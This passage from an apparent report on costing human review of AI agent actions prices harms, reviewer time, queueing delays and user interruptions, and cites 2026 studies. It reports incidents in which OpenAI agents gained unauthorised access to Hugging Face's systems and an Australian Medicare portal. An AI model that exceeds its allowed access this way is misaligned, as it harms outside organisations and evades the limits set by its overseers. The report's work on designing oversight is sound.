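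*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* objects to adding up burdens and losses across people. It proposes comparing them in pairs, starting with the person who bears the largest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss. Suppose a check makes 10,000 customers wait, at a cost of $1 each, and spares one outsider an expected loss of $5,000. The check fails a comparison of totals because the waiting costs $10,000, but it passes a pairwise comparison because no customer loses more than $1. The review rule uses totals, so a deployer who finds the pairwise comparison more convincing needs a separate rule for such cases.

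### How much of others' losses reaches the deployer

Liability usually shifts only a fraction of victims' losses to the deployer, so a separate third-party column is still needed. Suppose half of the relatives learn of a leak, a fifth of those make a claim, and half of the claimants win full compensation. The pharmacy then pays an average of 5% of their $3,000 loss, or $150. This raises its own harm price to $2,150 and lowers its threshold only from 0.30% to 0.28%.

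Damages are still a useful source of prices, because courts assign monetary values to harms that have no market price, including some privacy harms. To price a victim's loss, the deployer should use the full award and not multiply it by the chance that the deployer will have to pay.

A California law in effect since January prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This removes one obstacle for victims, but they still have to prove the rest of their case.

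Contracts can change who pays without changing the harm. The pharmacy's terms of service might cap what customers can claim, where the law allows it, and the agent's supplier might agree to reimburse the pharmacy. Both clauses lower the pharmacy's own loss, but a leak harms the customer just as much. The relatives have signed nothing and had no chance to bargain over the terms.

Insurance can shift some losses back to the deployer through premiums. Htin compares this to the Hand formula, since a firm will adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums. The incentive works only if the premium depends on the review policy. If the premium is flat, the pharmacy can save money by skipping reviews while the insurer pays for the leaks. Losses above the coverage limit fall on the pharmacy or the victims of the leaks.

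A company also cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $50 million of harm to outsiders. The expected loss is $50, but a pharmacy with $5 million in assets has an expected loss of only $5. If a reviewer catches half of harmful actions, a review prevents $25 of expected loss overall but only $2.50 of the pharmacy's own, less than the $3 it pays for the review. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes an earlier cyberattack on MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, that exposed the information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration.

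### Incidents that harmed outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face investigated and contained the intrusion itself. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that developers and researchers could build better defences, Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The figure was not an estimate of the company's loss. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), Delangue's reasons for not suing included that the company, with about 200 people, lacked the resources for long litigation. OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026).

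The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had indicated it would not sue, and that LASST said no agent had hacked LASST itself, to its knowledge. LASST claims as its loss the staff time and resources it diverted to explaining the incident to regulators and civil society. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* notes that LASST wants an injunction and its legal costs, not damages, so a victory would not repay Hugging Face.

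In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The clearest cost was the government's work in responding. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, confirmed the vulnerability and analysed it overnight, and that a taskforce and a rapid review followed. It gives no figure for the cost of this work, which taxpayers paid for. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, police did not investigate because nobody had formally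 reported a crime, and OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences.

OpenAI learned of the access in August and notified Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that such notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Victims who never hear of a breach cannot claim for it. The Australian government has since accepted recommendations on incident reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty.

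These incidents provide little basis for pricing leaked personal records. Katie Nadro, a lawyer cited by Infobae, said that no reported case of runaway agents had led to a confirmed breach of regulated third-party data. The incidents do show that an outsider's first cost may be staff time, which a deployer can price at a wage. If a clinic would need five hours of staff time at $60 an hour to sort out a misdirected message from the pharmacy's agent, the third-party price starts at $300.

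### Poorer people's losses

A price based on what people would pay to avoid a harm also reflects what they can afford. Suppose a leak would distress two customers equally. One earns $30,000 a year and would pay $500 to avoid it, while the other earns $120,000 and would pay $2,000. If the pharmacy priced each customer's harm at these figures, a $4 review that catches half of harmful actions would be worth its cost once the chance of a leak exceeded 1.6% for the first customer and 0.4% for the second. An export with a 1% chance of a leak would get a human check only if it contained the richer customer's records. Prices based on court awards can have a similar bias, because compensation for lost earnings is lower for people who earn less.

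The simplest remedy is to use the same price for everyone. At the average of $1,250, both customers have a threshold of 0.64%, and both exports get a check. This is probably enough for most deployers.

Distributional weights go further by multiplying each person's loss by a number that falls with income, on the grounds that a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them. A common formula is

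weight = (average income / person's income)^η,

where η (eta) describes how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If the average income is $60,000 and η is 1, the weights are 2 and 0.5, and both customers' losses become $1,000. If η is 2, the weights are 4 and 0.25, and the losses become $2,000 and $500. The poorer customer's distress now counts four times as much as the richer customer's, although the two are equally upset.

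The choice of η is partly a moral judgement, so critics can fairly say that weights make a price list harder to defend. Weights can also justify spending that the poorer person would not choose. With η at 2 and a 0.5% chance of a leak, a review prevents a weighted expected loss of $5 for the poorer customer, which seems to justify its $4 cost. The unweighted expected loss is only $1.25, so he would rather have the $4. Opponents of weights conclude that governments should help poorer people through taxes and benefits and leave safety decisions unweighted. Supporters can reply that the pharmacy would not give him the $4 if it skipped the review.

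Whether the review is worthwhile also depends on who pays for it, because the weights apply to costs as well. If the pharmacy passes the whole $4 on to the poorer customer, the weighted cost is $16, and the review is no longer worthwhile. To use individual weights, the pharmacy would also have to collect or guess its customers' incomes, which would give it more sensitive data to protect.

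## Pricing the reviewer's time

The pharmacy's figure of $3 per review is based on an assumed three minutes of staff time at $60 an hour. A deployer needs evidence for both the time and the hourly cost. When reviewers are scarce, their time should be priced above even an accurate hourly cost.

### From a wage to an hourly cost

Customer service representatives in the United States earn an average of $46,590 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Over a standard year of 2,080 hours, that is $22.40 an hour, or $1.12 for three minutes.

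Employers also pay for leave, insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that an hour of work cost private employers an average of $46.89 in June 2026, including $14.07 in benefits. In the bureau's March figures, wages made up 68.7% of the cost of office and administrative staff and 69.2% of the cost of professionals. Dividing the customer service representative's hourly wage of $22.40 by 0.687 gives an hourly cost of about $32.60.

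A pharmacist costs about three times as much. Becker's Hospital Review reports a mean salary of about $140,180 in 2025, which comes to $67.39 an hour in wages and about $97.39 with benefits.

| Cost per hour of reviewing | Customer service representative | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $32.60 | $97.39 |
| Paid time not spent reviewing | $10.87 | $32.46 |
| Training | $1.63 | $4.87 |
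| Supervision, office space and software licences | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Total | $60.10 | $149.72 |
| Three-minute review | About $3.00 | About $7.50 |

The middle three rows are assumptions. Reviewers spend a quarter of their working hours in meetings, on breaks or waiting for requests, which adds a third to the cost of each hour of reviewing. They also need 60 hours of training for every 1,200 hours of reviewing.

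The table leaves out the cost of building the approval screen because that cost is the same however many actions the staff review. It matters when the pharmacy decides whether to have a gate at all. Spreading it over individual reviews would raise the threshold for review, so the pharmacy would skip worthwhile reviews without recovering any of the money.

A more expensive reviewer can be worth the extra cost. Suppose an order change has a 0.01% chance of causing an injury priced at $200,000, so the expected loss is $20. If a customer service representative would catch 10% of such errors, the review prevents $2 of expected loss and costs $4, including the user's wait. A pharmacist who would catch 80% prevents $16 of expected loss at a cost of $8.50. For a misdirected export, where the reviewer only has to compare two addresses, a pharmacist would probably catch no more errors than the representative.

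An outside lawyer's fee already covers benefits and overhead, so the pharmacy should not add them again. It should also check how the firm bills. At an assumed $300 an hour, three minutes of review would cost $15, but a firm that bills in six-minute units would charge $30.

### How long a review takes

The three minutes are harder to support than the $60, because published figures often measure elapsed time rather than time spent reviewing. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, counts the hours between the opening of a code change and the submission of a review. By this measure, reviewers took longer as they gained experience, even though they approved more. The study suggests a growing backlog may explain this better than slower reading. *Who Approved This?* (2026), on coding agents at a fintech startup, warns that the time from opening a change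 to its first approval also includes time spent writing the code.

In *ReLEAF* (2026), participants used an AI checker to help prepare requests to analyse shared data. Most reviews of these requests finished within 30 minutes in one cycle of the study and within 10 minutes in the next. Ten minutes would cost $10 at the pharmacy's rate. Checking new analysis code is more like checking a database write than checking a refund, so the pharmacy should probably not assume three minutes for every review.

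The pharmacy's own logs are a better source. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting approval latency, rejection rates and sampled review quality, among other evidence on human approval. To calculate labour time from latency, the software must also record when the reviewer opened the request. The pharmacy should use the mean review time for each type of action, not the median. If nine reviews in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 12, the median is two minutes, but the pharmacy pays for an average of three.

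The logs also help estimate the cost of wrongly refusing good actions, but a rejection rate alone doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. In *ReLEAF*, reviewers rejected 3 of 100 requests for one task and 10 of 103 for another. The reasons included programming errors and poorly formulated research questions, and few rejections concerned the risk of disclosing data. Rejecting a request for errors like these neither stops a serious harm nor blocks a good request. The pharmacy therefore needs someone to recheck a sample of its refusals. At the rates assumed earlier, wrong refusals add about $1 to the review cost, bringing it to $5. A deployer that includes this dollar in c should use the simple threshold, because the longer formula would count it twice.

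### When there are too few reviewers

The hourly cost is the right price only if the pharmacy can get another hour of reviewing for that amount. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly a deployer can run short of review time. Its data come from a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

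One study estimated the effect of AI on output by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Its main estimate is a 46% increase at the April 2026 level of use. Total pull requests grew more, to 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

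| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the missing reviews may have been worth little. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The review figures are also simple trends from one company with unlimited AI budgets, and they do not isolate the effect of AI.

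Individual users may stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that in 80 of them, users had let agents act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

### The shadow price of a reviewer's minute

When review hours are fixed, reviewing one action means not reviewing another. The true cost of a minute of review is then the loss it would have prevented in its best alternative use, which economists call the shadow price.

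Suppose the pharmacy's 500 riskier actions fall into four types, which differ in how long a review takes and how much expected loss it prevents. Reviewing all 500 still takes 25 hours a day and prevents $7,500 in expected losses.

| Type of action | Number per day | Minutes per review | Expected loss prevented per review | Saving after the $1 wait | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 100 | 2 | $23 | $22 | $11 |
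| Public replies | 100 | 1 | $10 | $9 | $9 |
| Order changes | 150 | 2 | $9 | $8 | $4 |
| Database writes | 150 | 6 | $19 | $18 | $3 |

At $1 a minute for staff, every review in the table is worth its cost. If the pharmacy has only 15 hours, or 900 minutes, it should start at the top of the table and work down until the time runs out. Exports, public replies and order changes take 600 minutes, and the remaining 300 cover 50 of the 150 database writes. The last minute saves $3, so the shadow price is $3 a minute, or $180 an hour. With only eight hours, the time would run out during the order changes, and the shadow price would be $4 a minute.

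Six minutes of review could cover one database write and save $18, or three order changes and save $24 in total. Ranking by saving per review would put database writes second, ahead of order changes, because it ignores how long each review takes.

The shadow price replaces the staff cost in c rather than adding to it, because the pharmacy pays for the 15 hours whatever the staff review. A three-minute review now costs $10, with $9 for the reviewer's time and $1 for the wait, so the threshold for a $2,000 harm rises from 0.4% to 1%. In the first section, reviewing the account merge cost $4 and prevented $5 of expected losses. The review now costs more than it prevents, so the merge should go ahead unchecked.

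Requests arrive throughout the day, so the software cannot sort them all in advance. It can use the $3 as a cut-off, which staff can adjust if they keep running out of time or work. A minute of staff time can also be worth less than the wage. If the pharmacy had 30 hours of staff time and only 25 hours of worthwhile reviews, it would lose nothing by using a spare minute, though the user would still have to wait.

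A shadow price far above the wage is a reason to hire. At 15 hours of review, one more hour would save $180 and cost $60, and this remains true until the pharmacy can review all 500 actions. The price of review time should therefore depend on scarcity mainly when recruitment is slow, the workload jumps suddenly, or few people have the necessary expertise.

### Risk and the value of a review

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar ranking of AI-generated answers. Its score multiplies the estimated chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by its impact, then divides by the cost of the review. In this report's terms, the score is p × e × L / c, with ease of correction in place of the catch rate.

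They tested it on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With a budget of 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers, they compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by the full score, using the same risk estimates for both. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and the full score left 60.0%. Good risk estimates made a near tie almost inevitable, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers and both rankings nearly reached that limit.

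The rankings differed in how many errors reviewers could fix. Park and colleagues used fixed rules to decide which answers a reviewer could correct from the available evidence. Ranking by risk selected about 43 correctable answers, leaving 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, while the full score selected about 102, leaving 71.6%. However, when they weighted errors by severity, the share left unreviewed rose from 54.9% to 66.8% under the full score, because serious errors were often hard to correct.

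That drawback matters less for an approval gate, where a reviewer can refuse a dangerous export without knowing how to fix it. The pharmacy should rank by the chance of catching the harm rather than the ease of repairing it. The test is weak evidence for ranking by saving per minute because it involved no human reviewers and its main comparison gave every review the same cost, although a side check with varying costs gave similar results. The advantage depended on ease-of-correction scores that the researchers set by hand, and it disappeared when they raised the underlying ratings by 0.2.

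Good ranking can greatly reduce the number of reviewers a deployer needs. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a minimum share of outputs that humans must review to reach a quality target:

minimum share = (target − unaided success rate) / ((1 − unaided success rate) × catch rate).

If the AI gets 55% of outputs right, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the target is 80% correct, reviewers must check 85% of outputs. Azevedo concludes that below this share, no way of dividing the work can maintain quality. But the formula uses one success rate for all outputs, and a deployer that can tell risky outputs from safe ones needs far fewer reviews. The pharmacy stops an average of 3.75 harmful actions a day by reviewing its 500 riskier actions. If it chose actions at random, it would need to review 7,500 to stop as many.

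### Adding an automated first check

The other 9,500 daily actions contain about 2.5 harmful ones, too few to justify reviewing every action at $4 each. Suppose an automated check costs $0.02 per action and flags 1% of these actions, including 60% of the harmful ones. The pharmacy then pays $190 for the checks and $380 for human reviews of the 95 flagged actions. Those 95 include an average of 1.5 harmful actions. The reviewer stops half of them, which prevents $1,500 of expected losses for a total of $570.

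The average cost per screened action is $0.06, but each human review costs $4. The check makes review worthwhile by selecting riskier actions, so the probability of harm among the actions a person reviews is 1.6%, compared with about 0.03% without the check. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches flagged errors as reliably as other errors. If the check flags mainly obvious errors, the reviewer may do better. If the check and the agent use the same model, they may miss the same errors, and the 60% figure could be too optimistic.

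An automated check can also decide cases without a human reviewer. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent gathers evidence on business accounts, taking an average of 175 seconds per review, and software then decides routine cases. People still label cases, evaluate the system, and review a subset of managed accounts where a false alarm would do the most damage.

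Evaluation can be expensive when harm is rare. In the pharmacy example, the check passes more than 9,400 actions a day, about one of which is harmful. If staff reviewed 100 of those at random each day, at $3 each with no user waiting, they would need on average about 94 days and $28,200 to reach one harmful action, and they might not recognise it. Planting harmful test actions, which software blocks before they take effect, is a much cheaper way to measure what the check catches, provided the tests resemble the agent's real mistakes.

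## Pricing delay and interruption for users

The $4 review cost includes $1 for the user's wait, which is so far only an assumption. Holding an action for review can impose four separate costs:

- the time the user spends waiting;
- the break in concentration when the user has to return to the task or answer a question;
- the work the agent could have done while it was stopped;
- the harm that lateness itself causes, such as a prescription that misses the day's delivery.

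The costs of delay and interruption grow in different ways. Waiting costs a little more with each minute. A break in concentration may cost about as much after a ten-minute wait as after a twenty-minute one. A delay may cost nothing until a deadline passes, and then a great deal. A single rate per minute can therefore be badly wrong for some actions.

### The value of a user's time

Transport planners routinely put a price on waiting. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* mentions that safety rules sometimes slow travel, which is the same trade-off an approval gate creates. The department values travel time as a percentage of what people earn. Its *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) asks applicants to use the national values for travel time, even though it welcomes good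 local data on many other inputs. An applicant therefore cannot improve its case by assuming that its own drivers' time is worth more.

In a comparison for 2026 applications, Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal values for an hour of personal travel as $21.80 on local trips and $28.20 between cities, in 2024 dollars. The June 2026 figures in the previous section imply an average private-sector wage of $32.82 an hour, so an hour of local travel is valued at roughly two-thirds of an hour's pay, ignoring the difference in years. Caltrans also notes that the federal guidance doubles the value for time spent waiting, so an hour at a bus stop is valued at $43.60.

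A customer watching a progress bar loses time much as someone waiting at a bus stop does. A customer who puts the phone away and cooks dinner loses much less, because the time still goes to something useful. The cost of that wait is the difference in value between what the customer would have done and what they do instead. The last row of the table below assumes that this difference is a tenth of the ordinary value.

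| What the customer does during the wait | Cost per hour | Cost of three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the screen | $43.60 | $2.18 |
| Loses the time at its ordinary value | $21.80 | $1.09 |
| Does something else | $2.18 | $0.11 |

The same reasoning applies to users at work. An employer pays an average of $46.89 for an hour of an employee's time, so three minutes of waiting with nothing else to do costs $2.34. If the employee can switch to another task that is 80% as valuable, the employer loses only 20% of that amount, or $0.47, because the other task still produces value.

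The pharmacy's $1 is therefore about right for a three-minute wait at the ordinary value of time, but far too high for a customer who is doing something else in the meantime. It can also be too low, because the wait includes the time a request spends in the queue before anyone opens it.

Over hundreds of reviews a day, an average rate is a reasonable way to price even a minute's delay, because such a delay occasionally makes someone miss a bus or a phone call. Some analysts argue that very small time savings have limited uses, an objection recorded in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance for the Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (1997). The objection has some force here, since few customers could do much with a spare minute.

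### What interruption experiments measured

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on interruptions. People who were interrupted during a task finished it faster than people who were not, with no difference in quality, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. A deployer that priced interruptions by completion time alone would therefore conclude that they save money. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment for the recovery cost of badly timed interruptions, which a reader could easily take to mean lost time.

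The price of an interruption should cover both the user's time and the strain. The time includes reading the request, answering it and returning to the previous task, and the software can partly measure it. The deployer can price the strain only by asking users what they would give up to avoid it. If a customer needs 30 seconds to confirm an address and another 30 to return to her task, that minute is worth about $0.36. Adding an assumed $0.25 for the strain brings the price to $0.61.

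The effect of an interruption on a task depends on when it comes, according to an experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) that Gulati and colleagues mention. A request that reaches a pharmacist between two customers should cost less than one that arrives during a consultation, even if both take three minutes to review.

A customer who stays at the screen loses the time spent waiting but isn't interrupted, while one who leaves loses little time but has to come back to the task later. Most people will stay for short waits and leave for long ones, so the cost to the customer should rise steeply over the first minutes and slowly after that. The pharmacy can help by telling customers how long the wait is likely to be.

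### How a queue multiplies the wait

A reviewer who takes three minutes per case on average can handle 20 cases an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly around the average, the standard formula for a single queue gives

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate),

where both rates are per hour and the result, in hours, includes the review itself.

| Requests per hour | Share of the hour spent reviewing | Mean time in the system | Combined time in the system for one hour's requests |
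|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 hours |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 hours |

Going from 18 to 19 requests an hour adds ten hours of waiting for every hour of operation. The extra request takes one hour, and the 18 existing requests each take half an hour longer, which adds the other nine. Going from 10 to 11 requests an hour would add only about 13 minutes in total.

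Even if customers do other things while they wait, those ten hours cost $21.80 at the $2.18 an hour assumed above. Adding $3 of staff time brings the cost of the nineteenth review to $24.80, which is more than the harm a review prevents for any action type in the previous section's table. The pharmacy should let that action through unchecked, refuse it or find another reviewer.

This delay cost is an alternative to the shadow price of review time from the previous section, and charging both for the same minutes would count the shortage twice. The shadow price applies when an extra review displaces another one. The queue then stays the same length, and the cost is the loss that the displaced review would have prevented. The delay cost applies when every request stays in the queue and the extra review makes the others wait longer.

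Waits depend on the spread of review times as well as the average. The earlier pattern, in which nine reviews take two minutes and the tenth takes 12, gives the same mean waits as the table. If every review took exactly three minutes, the time spent queueing would halve, and the total at 18 requests an hour would fall from 30 minutes to 16.5. A deployer can get part of this benefit by moving long reviews, such as those of database writes, to a separate reviewer.

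Sharing one queue helps even more. Suppose the pharmacy's 500 riskier actions arrive evenly over a ten-hour day, averaging 50 an hour, with three reviewers on duty. The mean time in the system is 18 minutes if each reviewer has a separate queue, but about seven minutes if all three take the next request from one queue. A fourth reviewer would cut it to under four minutes and save customers a combined total of about three hours of waiting per hour of operation. At $21.80 an hour, that saving is worth about $65, slightly more than the reviewer's $60. If most customers do something else while they wait, the saving is worth far less than the reviewer costs.

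The formula describes long-run averages. An agent working through a list may send 40 requests in a minute, which would make waits longer even if the hourly rate stayed the same.

### When lateness does the harm

An hourly rate for waiting doesn't account for the injuries that a late prescription can cause. Suppose a courier collects a pharmacy's parcels at 5 p.m., and an order that misses the collection arrives a day late. If the inconvenience is priced at $10 and one late order in 5,000 leads to an injury priced at $200,000, the expected cost of injury is $40 per late order, and the total price of a late order is $50.

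In the previous section's example, reviewing an order change took two minutes and prevented $9 of expected loss. After $2 of staff time and $1 for the wait, the pharmacy is $6 better off. That advantage disappears if the review has more than a 12% chance of making the order miss the courier. The chance is close to zero at noon, but at 4:45 p.m., with a half-hour queue, the review will almost certainly make the order late and cost the pharmacy more than it saves.

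The pharmacy would do better to move the order change to the front of the queue than to skip the check. Everyone else would wait two minutes longer, which costs a few dollars at most if nine requests are in line. The software can reorder the queue automatically if each action has a deadline as well as a probability of harm.

Avoiding delay can also be a reason for review. Sending medicine to the wrong address usually delays it longer than a few minutes in a review queue would. The review cost should include only the delay that review adds, and the harm price should include the delay that the mistake would cause.

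### Asking only when the answer is worth it

Besides sending actions to staff, an agent can put a question to the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding when to do so. The agent starts with probabilities for what the user might want and works out the expected value of the best action it could take now. For each possible question, it then imagines every answer, updates the probabilities, finds the best action after each answer and averages the results. The improvement over acting now is the value of information, and the agent asks only if

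value of information − cost per question > 0.

If several questions pass, it asks the one with the highest net value and then repeats the calculation.

Suppose a customer wants an order sent to her "usual address" and her account has two. The agent is 90% sure which one she means, and a wrong delivery costs $30. Acting now has an expected loss of $3, which a reliable answer would remove, so the question is worth $3. An interruption costs $0.61, so the agent should ask. If it were 99% sure, the question would be worth only $0.30 and the agent should go ahead. This is the same calculation as the review rule, with the customer as a perfect reviewer.

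Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The language model itself supplied the probabilities and the imagined answers. In 18 of 20 conditions, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternatives, such as asking questions until the model reached a chosen level of confidence.

The exceptions matter to a deployer whose interruptions are expensive. In one set of tests, a correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. When each question deducted 0.05 points, the rule scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. When each question deducted 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. An agent with accurate probabilities would ask only when it expected to gain, so on average it could not do worse than one that never asks. The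 model must therefore have overestimated the value of its questions.

The researchers also chose the cost per question themselves rather than measuring it from users. They made it the same for the tenth question as for the first, which they call a simplification. Anyone applying the study's method would therefore still need a way to estimate the price of an interruption.

### Limiting the number of questions

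Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, come closer to measuring the burden on users. They set an interruption budget, which caps the number of questions per task, and an attention cost, which charges more for bad questions. Another language model rates each question for readability (r, from 0 to 20) and for how much the agent needs the answer (v, from 0 to 10). The cost of a question is

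1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

A clear, necessary question with ratings of 16 and 9 costs 1.3 units, while a confusing question about something the user has already said, with ratings of 10 and 2, costs 2.3 units.

To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the cases where they chose between them. Ratings of how necessary the questions were matched their choices almost as often on their own (73.6%), while question length did little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do.

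The main experiment covered eight models and four kinds of customer service task. Without a limit, the agents averaged 49.4 points out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that agents with a budget keep 86–94% of their points. The last column is more informative, because agents that ask nothing already earn many of those points. Agents allowed a single question keep only about half of the points that asking adds.

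Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of attention cost. If completing a customer's request is worth $50, each point is worth $0.50, so those questions are worth asking only if a unit of the customer's attention costs less than $0.90. The best limit on questions varies by model. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as many points per unit as any other model and did best with two or three questions, while most others did best with one.

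Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%, and an adapted version of the value-of-information rule did not reduce it at all. The adaptation compared an estimate of information gained with a threshold and left out how much harm a wrong action would do, so the result does not refute Dong and colleagues, but it does suggest that the rule is fragile in practice.

A deployer should not apply such a question budget to its approval gates. Once the agents had used up their questions, they carried on without asking. That is tolerable when the question is about a customer's preferred package size, but not when it is about an export to an unknown address. Zhang and colleagues exempted mandatory confirmations from the budget for most of their results. They also used simulated users, who cannot lose patience or switch approval off, as real users sometimes do.

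### Choosing when to interrupt

A user's answer to an agent's question can lose value as the agent works. Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. On one benchmark, agents that learned a missing goal after 10% of the run solved 78% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. Agents that learned it after 30% of the run solved 50%, and learning it after 70% made no difference. Information about which data to use held its value until about halfway. Some of the groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because work toward the wrong goal is wasted.

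Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, turn this into a scheduling problem. An agent carries out a series of steps, and each has some chance of going wrong and spoiling everything after it. If the user finds an error at a confirmation point, she looks back through the steps since the last one, corrects the first mistake and waits while the agent repeats the work. The expected time from one confirmation point to the end of the task is

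time to confirm + P(no error) × remaining time + the sum, over each step where the first error could be, of P(first error there) × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + remaining time).

More frequent checks add time spent confirming but reduce time spent redoing work. The software works backwards from the last step to choose the confirmation points with the lowest total. In the shopping task, each of eight steps had an 87.5% chance of success, so the agent would finish without an error only 34% of the time.

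In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and cooking game tasks. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled confirmations reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Total time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. The researchers planted an error in six of every seven trials, so the saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

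The model measures cost only in time and weights every second equally. The agent was working for about 78% of the completion time, when a user outside the laboratory could have been doing something else. If those seconds were weighted a tenth as heavily as the seconds spent confirming, the best schedule would contain fewer checks.

Omitting other harms has the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues list financial loss, messages sent to the wrong person, deleted files and breaches of privacy among the harms their model leaves out, and they suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. If one of the pharmacy's exports has a 0.2% chance of going wrong and takes 20 seconds to repeat, the expected repeat time is 0.04 seconds, which is less than any confirmation would take. But repeating the export does not retrieve a file that a stranger has opened. At $21.80 an hour, the $2,000 harm price equals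 about 92 hours of a customer's time. Adding those hours to the time lost to each error would let the same model place confirmations sensibly.

### What a stopped agent costs

An idle agent costs almost nothing to run, so the cost of stopping it is the value of the work delayed or lost. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If the agent had stopped for approval at 10:30, he would have lost the night's work. During the day he often runs three or four agents at once, so a stop costs him less because he can turn to the others.

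Both available figures on delay and interruption come from Anthropic, whose coding tool has an auto mode in which software checks each action in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes. Vorwerck, also writing for Anthropic, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Neither account describes how Anthropic calculated its figure. Users who chose the mode when it was optional may already have been more productive or had more work suited to agents.

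The second figure does not translate directly into output. Suppose an agent used to stop after every five minutes of work and now stops after every 45. If the user takes one minute to respond each time, the agent gets about 17% more working time. If the user takes ten minutes, it gets nearly two and a half times as much as before. The cost of a stop therefore depends mostly on how quickly someone responds.

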